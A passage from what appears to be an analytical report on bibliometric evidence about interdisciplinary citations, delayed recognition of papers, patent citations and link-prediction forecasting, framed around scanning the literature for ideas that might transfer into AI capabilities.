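Among the 13 broad disciplines, electrical engineering and computer science is the closest to AI. The impact of its papers rose from 1.25 times the benchmark for the nearest pairs to 2.42 for the sixth group, then fell before reaching 2.46 for the farthest. That is one of the steeper increases, but the database covers conference papers poorly, so it misses much AI research. Larivière and colleagues also counted only references to works published since 2000, which would exclude the two main physics sources of the 2015 paper on diffusion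 models, from 1949 and 1997.

### Distant papers do worse

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They took articles published in 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics, and compared each article's citations over five years with the average for its field. Their regression controlled for field, country, and the numbers of authors and institutions, among other things.

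Rao-Stirling diversity had no detectable relationship with citations, but each of its three components did. For a paper with an average number of citations, an increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with roughly 17 percent more citations. The same increase in balance was associated with about 9 percent fewer citations, and in disparity with about 5 percent fewer. Apparently, the positive association with variety offset the negative associations with balance and disparity in the composite measure.

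They also tested for curved relationships and found that citations rise and then fall as each property increases. By their coefficients, citations peak at a disparity of about 0.29, while the average paper has 0.58. On this evidence, most papers would be cited more if they drew on more disciplines but closer ones. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this proximal interdisciplinarity, as opposed to distal interdisciplinarity, which draws a large share of its references from remote fields. Distal work may be cited less because it is harder to do and fails more often, or because readers are slow to see its value. Citation counts cannot distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, a scanner could benefit by finding valuable papers that other researchers overlook.

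More recent work on research teams has found similar results. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* measures the three properties in the past publications of a paper's authors and finds that impact tends to fall as balance and disparity rise. This is compatible with Shi and Evans's result about authors who publish for distant audiences, because a team of physicists with similar backgrounds can still publish for an audience far from physics.

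However, even the direction of disparity's effect is not settled. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, compared 646,669 articles from 2001 with others in the same journal. One standard deviation more disparity was associated with 5.8 percent more citations over 13 years, but with fewer over the first three, since distant work is often slow to gain recognition. Balance was again associated with fewer citations in the long run. But for one of their measures of balance, the strong negative effect disappeared when they included the length of the reference list in the regression.

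### How both results can hold

Larivière and colleagues analysed pairs of subdisciplines, while Yegros-Yegros and colleagues analysed whole papers, so the same paper can count as distant in one analysis and close in the other. Suppose a paper cites seven neighbouring disciplines, each 0.4 from the others, and one remote discipline that is 0.9 from all of them. It contributes seven distant pairs to the Larivière analysis. But it also contains 21 close pairs, so its disparity, the average distance across all pairs, is only 0.525, below average for the papers in the Yegros-Yegros regression.

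The regression implies almost no citation penalty for borrowing a single idea from a remote discipline. A fair model of such borrowing is a paper with 28 references spread evenly over the seven neighbouring disciplines, plus one reference to the remote discipline. By the linear coefficients, adding that one reference raises the citation measure by 0.017 through extra variety and by 0.008 through slightly worse balance, and lowers it by 0.020 through extra disparity. The net change is equivalent to less than 1 percent more citations. The evidence against distance applies mainly to papers that draw heavily on remote disciplines.

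The two teams also treated other influences on citations differently. Larivière and colleagues included review articles, which have long reference lists and usually attract many citations, while Yegros-Yegros and colleagues left them out. Larivière and colleagues used no regression, so large teams or international projects could account for part of their result. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found a tiny positive correlation between disparity and citations (0.019), but a negative effect after they added controls. They also suspect that Larivière and colleagues distorted some of the distances between subdisciplines by placing hundreds of them on a flat map.

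For anyone looking for rare breakthroughs, the most important difference may be how the studies measured citations. Larivière and colleagues averaged relative citation rates directly, so one very highly cited paper can raise the average for a whole group. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the relative rate, which reduces the influence of such papers.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten papers with close references each receive the average number of citations for their field, a relative rate of 1. Of ten papers with distant references, nine have a rate of 0.5 and one has a rate of 8. The distant papers look 25 percent better on the mean, at 1.25, but worse on the logarithmic measure, where they average 0.58 and the close papers 0.69. A funder who wants reliable results has reason to care about the nine disappointing papers, but a scanner is looking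 for the tenth, so a finding that distant papers do worse on a logarithmic average is only weak evidence against watching them.

### Evidence about the extremes

That example is relevant only if papers that draw on distant fields really do have more extreme results. Shi, Adamic and colleagues provide some evidence that they do in *The Impact of Boundary Spanning Scholarly Publications and Patents* (2009). They studied 5.6 million citations between articles in JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and 44.6 million between US patents. To measure how close two fields were, they compared the number of citations from one to the other with the number expected if authors cited at random.

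In the natural sciences and in patents, both the least-cited and the most-cited works tended to cite further outside their own field than works in between. Shi and colleagues call citing outside one's discipline "a gamble". Across all patents, citing nearby fields was associated with slightly more impact, but when they excluded the 40 percent of patents that were uncited, citing more distant fields was associated with more impact. In the social sciences, citing nearby fields was associated with more impact whether or not uncited works were included.

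A scanner can't use the improved result for patents, because nobody knows on publication day which patents will never be cited. Shi and colleagues also stress that any single citation has at most a very weak influence on a work's success.

Patents raise a further problem, since patent examiners add as many as two thirds of the citations. For patents from 2000 onwards, Shi and colleagues could distinguish examiners' citations from inventors'. Citing distant categories was associated with higher impact when inventors chose the citations, but not when examiners added them. This fits the idea that a distant reference is informative when it reflects something the inventor used.

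*Are top-cited papers more interdisciplinary?* (Chen, Arsenault and Larivière, 2015) found that the top 1 percent of papers by citations were more interdisciplinary than papers in lower ranks. However, it used the Simpson index, the same formula as Wahle and colleagues' diversity index, which ignores the distance between disciplines. Paper B above, which draws on many neighbouring disciplines, would score 0.80 on this index, higher than the 0.32 for paper A, which reaches into physics.

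Like the case histories of AI imports, their comparison starts from the successes, so it doesn't show what share of interdisciplinary papers reach the top 1 percent.

Uzzi and colleagues' hit rates remain better evidence on this point than the figures from Larivière and colleagues, because hit rates count whole papers that reached a fixed cutoff. In Larivière and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the pairs' citation rates rises from 0.45 in the nearest group to 0.97 in the farthest. But the rates for distant pairs are averages of fewer papers, and such averages vary more by chance.

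### What reviewers let through

All of these studies cover published work, so they share the problem Shi and Evans raised, that sceptical reviewers may let through only the best unusual papers. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, could check this because the Institute of Physics' publishing company gave them its records for 62 journals, including rejections. They analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2022.

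They judged how interdisciplinary a manuscript's topic was from its title and abstract, and how interdisciplinary its knowledge base was from its references. Earlier researchers had often mixed the two. They scored both with the integration index, another name for Rao-Stirling diversity. The two scores had a correlation of 0.56, but reviewers treated them differently. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of the references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase for the topic was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance.

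These differences are small, given that journals accepted a little over half of the manuscripts in the sample. Broad topics also did not lower a manuscript's chance of acceptance when its references were equally broad, and journals that the publisher classed as covering several fields favoured both kinds of breadth. Harsh reviewing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the link between distant references and citations, at least in the physical sciences.

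Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy had full records for 224,259 manuscripts, but they had to find titles, abstracts and references in a public database, so rejected work that never appeared anywhere is probably missing. Combinations of very distant fields were also scarce among these journals.

The distinction between topic and references resembles Shi and Evans's distinction between content and context. A scanner has reason to check both a paper's topic and its references, since a borrowed tool can appear in the references without changing the topic.

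### Do the measures agree with each other?

Comparing these studies assumes that they measure roughly the same thing. In *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, Wang and Schneider (2018) tested that assumption by applying 23 measures to the 224 subject categories of a large citation database. Some measures were redundant (two based on entropy were almost perfectly correlated), but others that should have agreed did not. Nanoscience, which most people would call interdisciplinary, ranked third on one measure and 209th on another.

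Rao-Stirling diversity depends heavily on how the distance between disciplines is calculated. Two disciplines can be treated as close if they cite the same third disciplines, or if they often cite each other. Both methods use a version of the cosine formula, but when Wang and Schneider averaged the index over the papers in each category, the two sets of averages had a correlation of only 0.18. With the second method, nearly every distance lies between 0.95 and 1, so neighbouring and remote fields count almost equally and the index behaves much like the Simpson index.

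A field's ranking also depends on the level of analysis. Mathematics ranked 221st when Wang and Schneider scored each paper and took the average, but 79th when they pooled all the references in the category, possibly because each mathematician cites a narrow range of work but those ranges differ enough to make the whole field look broad. The two methods can disagree this much about one field even though their rankings had an overall correlation of 0.91. Wang and Schneider recommend that policymakers stop using the current measures.

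That advice may be too strict for a scanner, who needs a rough filter more than a fair ranking of universities. But a scanner should at least check whether the same papers rank highest when the definition of distance changes. Fontana and colleagues also found a large overlap between Uzzi and colleagues' score and interdisciplinarity. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy cite a correlation of 0.887, so evidence linking both kinds of score to citations should not count as two independent findings.

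More seriously, a paper may cite another discipline without drawing much from it. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) rates how deeply papers engage with the works they cite, using about 35,000 pairs of citing paper and cited work. About 64 percent of the pairs fall at the lowest of five levels, and only 2.4 percent at the top two. Authors tend to engage less deeply with work from other disciplines, which they cite more often to back up a claim or define a term. Every measure described here treats a physics reference the same whether it supplies the central equation of a new AI method or a definition in the introduction, so someone has to read the paper to see how it uses the reference.

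## How long does recognition take?

A scanner who cannot read every paper could flag only those that other researchers have begun to cite. This delays detection, and papers with unusual combinations tend to be recognized late.

### A slow start for novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan provide the most detailed evidence on timing. They scored each article's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together. They followed 661,643 articles published in 2001 for 15 years, counting each article once in every field it belonged to, for a total of 1,038,238 entries. They called the top 1 percent in each field highly novel and the other articles with a new pair, about 10 percent of the total, moderately novel. They then compared both groups with articles that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length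 of the reference list.

Highly novel articles received 16 percent more citations on average, and the dispersion of their citations was 18 percent higher. They were overrepresented in both the most-cited and least-cited tenths, much as Fleming had found for patents. Their odds of reaching the most-cited 1 percent were 57 percent higher.

These estimates are less exact than they look. In a 2016 summary based on 14 years of citations and 1,056,936 entries, Wang and colleagues estimated an advantage of 15 percent for dispersion and 40 percent for the top 1 percent. The later version gives about 52 percent for the same 14-year window, so the extra year explains only part of the change.

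The advantage also took years to appear. The table shows how much higher or lower the odds of reaching the top 1 percent were for articles with new pairs than for articles with none, depending on how long Wang and colleagues counted citations.

| Years of citations | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3% | −10% |
| 4 | +15% | −7% |
| 5 | +17% | −4% |
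| 9 | +40% | +7% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

The differences of −3 and −4 percent are too small to distinguish from zero. Highly novel articles were therefore at a disadvantage for two years, even in the third, and ahead from the fourth. Moderately novel articles needed nine years to gain a clear advantage. The citation windows are also slightly shorter than stated, because the calendar year of publication counts as the first year. An article published in December 2001 had little more than two years to collect citations in its three-year window.

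Most of the eventual success of highly novel articles came from other fields. After 15 years, they had 95 percent higher odds of being in the top 1 percent by citations from outside their own field, but no advantage by citations from within it. In the third year, their odds were already about 40 percent higher by outside citations and 30 percent lower by citations from within their field. A scanner who counts all citations together at that point will see nothing unusual, but counting outside citations separately could reveal these papers earlier.

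Watching the leading journals would not solve the problem. Highly novel articles appeared in journals whose impact factors (a measure of average recent citations) were 17 percent lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles. Even those in high-impact journals were recognized slowly.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the delay with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans the face of a block of tissue, the blade shaves off a thin layer, and the cycle repeats. Both machines already existed, but together they let researchers trace connections between neurons automatically. The paper did not reach the top 1 percent of biology papers by citations until 2012.

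Its novelty score was in the top 1 percent for its field. All nine of its new journal pairs involve *Nature Materials*, which had launched only in 2002, so few papers had yet had a chance to cite it alongside a neuroscience journal. The paper was important, but it scored high largely because one of the journals it cited was new.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper repeated it within three years, and they excluded little-cited journals. Their findings held when they relaxed these rules, so a scanner who scores new pairs immediately can expect a similar pattern, at least in the natural sciences and engineering. Several findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, possibly because the database covers those fields poorly.

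### Sleeping beauties

Some papers, known as sleeping beauties, take much longer to be recognized. They receive few or no citations for years and then suddenly receive many, a change that bibliometricians call awakening. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, described the phenomenon as "delayed recognition" in 1980. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), his paper on the subject then went largely uncited for 28 years.

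Early studies defined sleeping beauties by arbitrary cutoffs, such as ten years of sleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cutoffs with a "beauty coefficient" that anyone can calculate for any paper. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then add up how far the real count falls below the line:

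*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

*c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication (year 0) to the peak. Suppose a paper has no citations until year 4, when it gets ten. The line passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so *B* is 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15. If the paper had also received two citations in each of years 1 to 3, *B* would be 4.5. If it had stayed uncited until a peak of ten in year 8, *B* would be 35. The awakening is the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line.

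Ke, Ferrara and colleagues calculated this coefficient for 22.4 million papers spanning more than a century. A 1906 paper on adsorption, the process by which molecules stick to a surface, had the highest coefficient, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, also awoke in 2002. But statisticians had been using the method for decades, often citing a 1933 account by Harold Hotelling or a textbook. An idea can be widely used while its original paper is rarely cited, so a late awakening does not prove that everyone had overlooked the idea.

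Other fields seem to play a large part in these revivals. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80 percent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This figure covers all citations over a paper's life, so it does not show who started each revival. In one case the trigger is fairly clear. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club that was splitting in two. It attracted little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted the club as a standard test for programs that find groups in networks. Citations rose sharply after a paper by Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the club in this way. An alarm based on citations to Zachary's study would therefore have come after someone had already connected it to network science.

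### How rare are they?

Glänzel and Garfield (2004) argued in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* that real examples of delayed recognition are rare. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues disagree, because their coefficients vary continuously, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The two positions are compatible, since a continuous range can still contain very few extreme cases. A scanner who has to choose which papers to read will care most about how few there are.

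van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, provide a base rate. They looked for medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. They found 5,247 from 1980 to 2007, compared with almost 4.3 million that were equally quiet at first and never reached the second threshold. That is about one in 800. Longer sleeps were rarer still. In the most recent data, the number of sleeping beauties fell roughly with the cube of the length of sleep, so sleeps of ten years were about an eighth as common as sleeps of five.

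Stricter definitions give much lower rates. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that 989,205 physics papers had no citations in their first five years, and only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years.

Papers that do wake can become important. Of the medical papers from 2000 that slept for five years, 57 percent had reached the most-cited tenth by 2018. An early citation count would have missed all of them. Van Raan found that the citation rate during sleep does not predict later impact, so a scanner could not use it to pick out the sleeping papers that will become important.

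### Do interdisciplinary papers wait longer?

Papers that draw on several fields might be slow to gain recognition if it often comes from outside a field. In *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 37 years of publications and found that more interdisciplinary papers took longer to reach their citation peak and to collect half of their citations. This delay appeared in almost all disciplines and periods, and team size and the conventionality of the references explained only part of it.

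The size of the delay depends on how one measures it. *Interdisciplinarity and Citation Impact*, a University of Hong Kong article, reports from the same study that average citations peaked after seven years for highly interdisciplinary papers, five for the middle group and three for the least interdisciplinary. However, the 2022 preprint, *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research*, reports that highly interdisciplinary papers by prominent scientists in prestigious journals took only about 3 percent longer to reach their citation peak than similar papers with low interdisciplinarity. For small teams, the difference was 2.9 percent. If a typical paper peaks after ten years, a 3 percent delay is less than four months.

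Both results can be correct, because the peak of an average curve differs from the average of individual peaks. If a curve is nearly flat between its third and seventh years, a slight change in citations can move its peak by four years. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much longer a scanner would wait for an individual paper. The preprint also reports a larger difference at the extreme, where the most interdisciplinary tenth of papers from the 1970s were 25 percent more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth.

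*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025) suggests one reason for delays. It examines whether the works in a paper's reference list cite one another. If 15 of 20 references cite nothing else on the list and five do, the paper's "knowledge independence" is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. Across 53.8 million papers, those with higher knowledge independence were more disruptive but received fewer citations, and later. Yu and colleagues think that ideas spread more easily when they build on a connected body of work, because its readers already know most of it.

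Like some of the novelty scores, this measure could miss a transfer into AI, because a single physics reference among closely linked machine-learning references would barely change it.

### From paper to patent

Patent citations can also show that someone has found a use for an idea. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) checked whether patents had cited "sleeping beauties", papers that were rarely cited for ten years and later became well cited. Patents had cited 16 percent of those in physics, 23 percent in chemistry, and 29 percent in engineering and computer science. The figure for all papers is about 4 percent, but this comparison favors sleeping beauties because all of them eventually became well cited. A fairer test would compare them with other papers that received as many citations.

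The first patent citation came after an average of 13.7 years in physics, 12.4 in chemistry and 11.8 in engineering and computer science. Individual delays ranged from one to 29 years. The delay seemed to shrink over time. In engineering and computer science, it fell from 12.4 years for papers from 1980–1982 to 9.1 for those from 1992–1994. Some of this fall is an artefact, because a paper from 1980 had more than 30 years to receive a first citation and a paper from 1994 had fewer than 20, so the longest delays are missing from the later group.

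Among the five-year sleeping beauties in medicine that patents eventually cited, 47 percent had their first patent citation while still asleep. Van Raan and Winnink report that this share rose from about 25 percent in the 1980s to between 70 and 80 percent in the 2000s. The true rise is probably smaller, because these results have the same problem. The patent data ended in 2016, so a 2007 paper that a patent first cited in 2020 would not count. The 47 percent figure still suggests that inventors often use a paper before scientists take much notice of it.

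Of the five most-cited papers that van Raan examined, three had a patent citation before their scientific awakening and two had one afterwards. A 1992 paper on the shape of optical fibres received its first patent citation after four years and awoke seven years after that. A 1992 paper on queues in radio networks awoke in 2003, but no patent cited it until 2008. Van Raan suggests that the patent may have triggered scientific interest in the fibre paper, but the order of events is weak evidence of that.

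Patents may be a useful second source because they point to different papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated each paper's beauty coefficient twice, once using citations from papers and once using citations from patents. Of the papers in the top 1 percent for the patent-based coefficient, only 5 percent were also in the top 1 percent for the paper-based one. Watching patents adds another delay, since patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it.

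### When would an alarm sound?

Suppose a physics paper appears in January 2012 and draws little attention. An AI researcher publishes a paper connecting it to AI in January 2027, and an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability in January 2030. As in the earlier example, analysts need six months to review a batch of alarms.

| What sets off the alarm | Alarm | After review | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
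| The source appears | January 2012 | July 2012 | 17.5 years |
| Three years of citations to the source | January 2015, if at all | July 2015 | 14.5 years |
| The bridge appears | January 2027 | July 2027 | 2.5 years |
| Three years of citations to the bridge | January 2030 | July 2030 | None (six months late) |

The two longest lead times are mostly theoretical. In 2012 nothing connected the physics paper with AI, and in 2015 it had too few citations to trigger an alert. Even if physicists had cited it heavily, their citations would have shown only that it mattered to physics.

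In this example, waiting for the bridge paper to be cited leaves no time to prepare. Whether a scanner can wait depends on how fast the transfer happens. It could have waited for diffusion models but not for Muon.

Waiting makes an alarm much more accurate, at least for predicting citations. In the data from 2001, 3.14 percent of highly novel articles were in the top 1 percent by citations after 15 years, compared with 0.90 percent of articles with no new pair. This gap is wider than the adjusted odds suggest, partly because articles with longer reference lists tend to be both more novel and more cited. A scanner who flagged every highly novel article at publication would have had precision and recall of about 3 percent each.

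Suppose the scanner instead waits three years and flags the most-cited 1 percent of papers. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 between being in the top 1 percent at three years and at 15. For two groups of this size, that implies an overlap of about 46 percent, which would be both the precision and the recall. Some of the overlap is automatic, because the 15-year total includes the first three years. Still, three years of citations are far more informative than the novelty score, but waiting for them reduces the lead time. Counting only citations from other fields might work better for finding transfers, but Wang and colleagues do not report how well early outside citations predict later ones.

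A long delay in recognition gives a scanner years to find the source paper before anyone connects it to AI (fifteen years in the example). But most overlooked papers never gain recognition, and only a small share of those that do will have anything to do with AI. To pick the right one, a scanner would have to predict the connection itself by working out which AI problem the paper could help to solve.

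## Can models forecast which ideas will be combined next?

Researchers have trained models to forecast which pairs of concepts, not yet studied together, will soon appear in the same paper. This task is called link prediction. A model that did it well could identify a combination before anyone had tried it, so a scanner would no longer have to wait for a paper that connects the two concepts.

### From papers to a ranked list

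In a concept network, each point is a concept, and two points are linked once a paper has mentioned both concepts in its title or abstract. Each link has the paper's date, so a researcher can rebuild the network as it stood at the end of any year.

To train a model, the researcher takes pairs of ideas that had no link in 2016, describes each pair with numbers calculated from the 2016 network, and labels it by whether it had a link by 2019. The model then ranks the pairs still unlinked in 2019 by how likely they are to link by 2022. The researcher checks the ranking against the papers from those three years, which were not used in training.

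Many of the numbers describe how many neighbours two concepts share, a neighbour being any concept with a link to both. One of the most widely used is the Adamic–Adar index, which Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar published in 2003 in a study of personal web pages:

AA(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1 / ln |*N*(*w*)|

The sum covers every concept *w* linked to both *u* and *v*, and |*N*(*w*)| is the number of neighbours of *w*. A shared neighbour counts for more if it has few links of its own, just as two people are more likely to meet if they share an obscure hobby than if they both watch football.

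In an invented fragment of a network, "neural network" has 20 neighbours, including "Langevin dynamics", "image denoising" and "speech recognition". "Score matching" has only three: "Langevin dynamics", "image denoising" and "neural network". "Jarzynski equality" has one, "free energy", which has no link to any of the other terms.

| Unlinked pair | Shared neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics and image denoising | Score matching, neural network | 1/ln 3 + 1/ln 20 = 1.24 |
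| Langevin dynamics and speech recognition | Neural network | 1/ln 20 = 0.33 |
| Jarzynski equality and image denoising | None | 0 |

The last pair resembles the connection behind diffusion models. It scores zero, like every other pair without a shared neighbour, so a scanner relying on the index would have no reason to look at it.

### Four decades of forecasts

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb, had unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some of them. Linking two topics through a third that they share, as Swanson did with blood viscosity, became known as literature-based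 discovery. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026) traces several later programs for generating hypotheses to this tradition.

The 2021 Science4Cast competition applied link prediction to AI research. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers. About 18 million of the 2.1 billion possible pairs were linked. Contestants received ten million unlinked pairs and had to rank them by how likely they were to become linked.

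The best models reached an AUC of about 0.93, meaning that a pair that later formed had about a 93 percent chance of ranking above one that did not. Counting shared neighbours, which requires no training, did almost as well as the best trained models. Adding up the links each concept already had beat some of the trained models. When the task was to find pairs that would soon appear together in at least three papers, the AUC exceeded 0.99, and Krenn and colleagues could not explain why these pairs were so predictable.

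However, the concepts came only from AI papers. A physics idea that no AI paper had mentioned was not in the network, so no model could pair it with anything. The list of concepts also benefited from hindsight, because it drew on papers up to 2020. The 2019 network contains 1,247 concepts with no links, and someone compiling the list in 2019 might not have known to include some of them.

DELPHI, a program that James Weis and Joseph Jacobson published in 2021, predicts which biotechnology papers will become important rather than which ideas will be combined. It uses changes in the network around a paper to predict whether the paper will be among the most central 5 percent for its age. In a blinded test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. But a test on landmarks alone doesn't measure how many unimportant papers the program would also have flagged.

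Jamshid Sourati and James Evans added people to the network in 2023. Each paper links its authors, the materials or drugs it studies, and the properties it mentions. As Wu and colleagues explain, the program takes many random walks through this network and learns to place items close together if they occur on the same walks. It then ranks materials by how close they are to a target such as "thermoelectric". Sourati and Evans reported that including authors improved the precision of some forecasts by up to 400 percent, especially where little had been published. This makes sense, because transferring an idea requires someone who knows both fields, or who knows someone who does.

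Such forecasts also depend on settings that are hard to choose in advance. When Wu and colleagues reran the method on thermoelectric materials and COVID-19 drugs, using more walks sometimes made the ranking worse, and they could identify the best number only once the later discoveries were known. They devised a check that doesn't require knowing those discoveries. Its choices came within 1.86 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, on average, measured by how many later discoveries ranked high.

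Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would attract citations. They built a network of 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics and recorded, for each link, the citations of the papers that created it. A neural network used 141 numbers per pair to predict whether papers joining the two concepts would collect at least 100 citations within three years, with an AUC of 0.948. Of the 694 million pairs still unlinked in January 2023, it ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" highest, a suggestion Gu and Krenn consider very risky.

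### What a high AUC leaves out

A small example shows how AUC works. A model scores five pairs. The two that later form get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that never form get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible comparisons between a pair that forms and one that doesn't, the model scores the forming pair higher in five, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If each of the three pairs that never form were replaced by a million pairs with the same score, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a million false alarms would rank above the pair that scored 0.4.

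In real concept networks, only a small share of possible pairs ever form, so even a model with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 forms and that a model has a recall of 95 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent of the pairs that never form, which corresponds to an AUC of at least about 0.95. Among a million pairs, the model flags 95 of the 100 that form and 49,995 that do not, so only about 0.2 percent of the flagged pairs form.

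*Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract concepts from 221,000 abstracts. It then tested several forecasting models on two million pairs of unlinked concepts, 307 of which became linked between 2020 and 2022. The model based on network features had an AUC of 0.91. At its standard setting, it correctly predicted 213 of the 307 links but also predicted about 121,000 that didn't form, so only about one in 570 of its predicted links formed. The best model had a higher AUC, 0.94, but at the same setting the rate was only about one in 650.

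Marwitz and colleagues do not see the false alarms as a serious problem, because they want to inspire materials scientists and a pair that has not formed may still be a good idea. They did not try to find a better setting. But false alarms matter more to a scanner with a fixed number of analysts, who can review only so many pairs. In Gu and Krenn's network, a setting that caught 83 percent of the pairs that went on to receive at least ten citations also flagged 10 percent of the rest. Flagging 10 percent of all 694 million unlinked pairs would produce about 69 million alarms.

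*Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) warns that AUC can be deceptive in link prediction and recommends plotting precision against recall instead. Researchers still often report AUC first. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), Maillart, Chataing and colleagues report AUCs from 0.954 to 0.967 for quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, at every horizon from one to five years. Impressively, the same settings worked in all four domains, though the researchers trained and tested a separate model in each.

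Maillart and colleagues also set an easier target than predicting when two ideas will first be combined. They counted a link only if enough papers in a year mentioned both concepts, and by 2023 the threshold was seven papers. A pair could therefore be new to their network years after someone first combined the two concepts. They also included pairs that were already linked. Whether a link already existed was the most informative feature for long forecasts, while the Adamic–Adar index was the most informative for short ones. *Evaluating Link Prediction Accuracy on Dynamic Networks with Added and Removed Edges* (2016) recommends scoring new and recurring links separately, since most links in a changing network have occurred before.

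### A list that is mostly right and mostly incomplete

The most useful evidence for a scanner comes from power engineering, because it includes the precision of a short list of forecasts. In *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026) trained a model on 1.1 million papers. A language model first labelled each concept as a problem, a method, an object, a setting or a metric, so the forecasts can specify which method will be linked to which problem. For the test, they paired the 1,500 methods that researchers were using most in December 2019 with the 1,500 most studied problems and objects, and kept the 2,046,140 pairs that had no link.

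Within 24 months, 1.75 percent of those pairs had formed. Of the 100 pairs that the model ranked highest, 72 had formed, compared with 23 of the top 100 from the Adamic–Adar index. When the model forecast from December 2015, only 49 of its top 100 formed, which is still 35 times the base rate.

Sui and colleagues also ran a stricter test using only pairs that no earlier paper had mentioned together under any variant of their names. Half of the top 100 pairs formed within 24 months, against a base rate of 1.02 percent, and 92 had formed by March 2026. An analyst could reasonably read a list of 100 pairs in full.

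The list includes very few of the pairs that formed, though. A base rate of 1.75 percent means that about 35,800 pairs formed, so the 72 correct forecasts amount to a recall of 0.2 percent. Of the top 1,000 pairs, 57 percent formed, which raises recall to 1.6 percent. If ten of the 35,800 had led to something dangerous, and the model had ranked them like any other pair that formed, a scanner would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one by reading the top 100, and about a 15 percent chance by reading the top 1,000.

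The extra warning is also fairly short. Among the highest-ranked pairs that formed, the median wait was 13 to 16 months for a paper that described a relation between the two concepts, and 23 months for one that only mentioned both. A correct forecast would therefore give a scanner one or two years more warning than watching for the bridge itself, which could matter a lot for a transfer as fast as Muon.

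### Nearby ideas and distant ones

Forecasts that rely on shared neighbours should work best for ideas that are already close, and Marwitz and colleagues are among the few to have tested this. They measured the distance between two concepts as the number of links on the shortest path between them, so two concepts with a shared neighbour are at distance two.

Of the 307 new pairs, 290 had been at distance two and only 17 at distance three. There were also more unlinked pairs at distance three, so a pair's chance of becoming linked was about one in 66,000 there, compared with one in 3,000 at distance two. The model based on network features identified 73 percent of the new pairs at distance two but only one of the 17 at distance three.

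Adding information about what the concepts mean helped. A model that used a language model's numerical representations of the concepts identified six of the 17 distant pairs, but it also raised about 26,000 false alarms at that distance, compared with 5,300 for the original model. Seventeen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with those from other networks. *Systematic Biases in Link Prediction* (2018) found that simple neighbour-based methods were strongly biased towards short-distance links. In *MODEL* (2020), the Adamic–Adar index and two similar measures always did worst on pairs with no shared neighbours, while methods that learn a position for each point in the network did better.

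The pattern does not always hold. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared how accurately missing links could be recovered between pairs two and three steps apart in several networks. Accuracy usually differed between the two distances, but neither was consistently easier. This task differs from forecasting because the missing links already exist.

Path length is also a poor measure of how far apart two fields are. In the materials network, "mechanical property" and "x ray diffraction" are linked to most other concepts, so almost any two ideas are within three steps of each other. Two concepts from unrelated fields can be at distance two because papers on both mention the same laboratory technique. The 73 percent recall at distance two may therefore include some surprising combinations, but counting them would require sorting the pairs by field.

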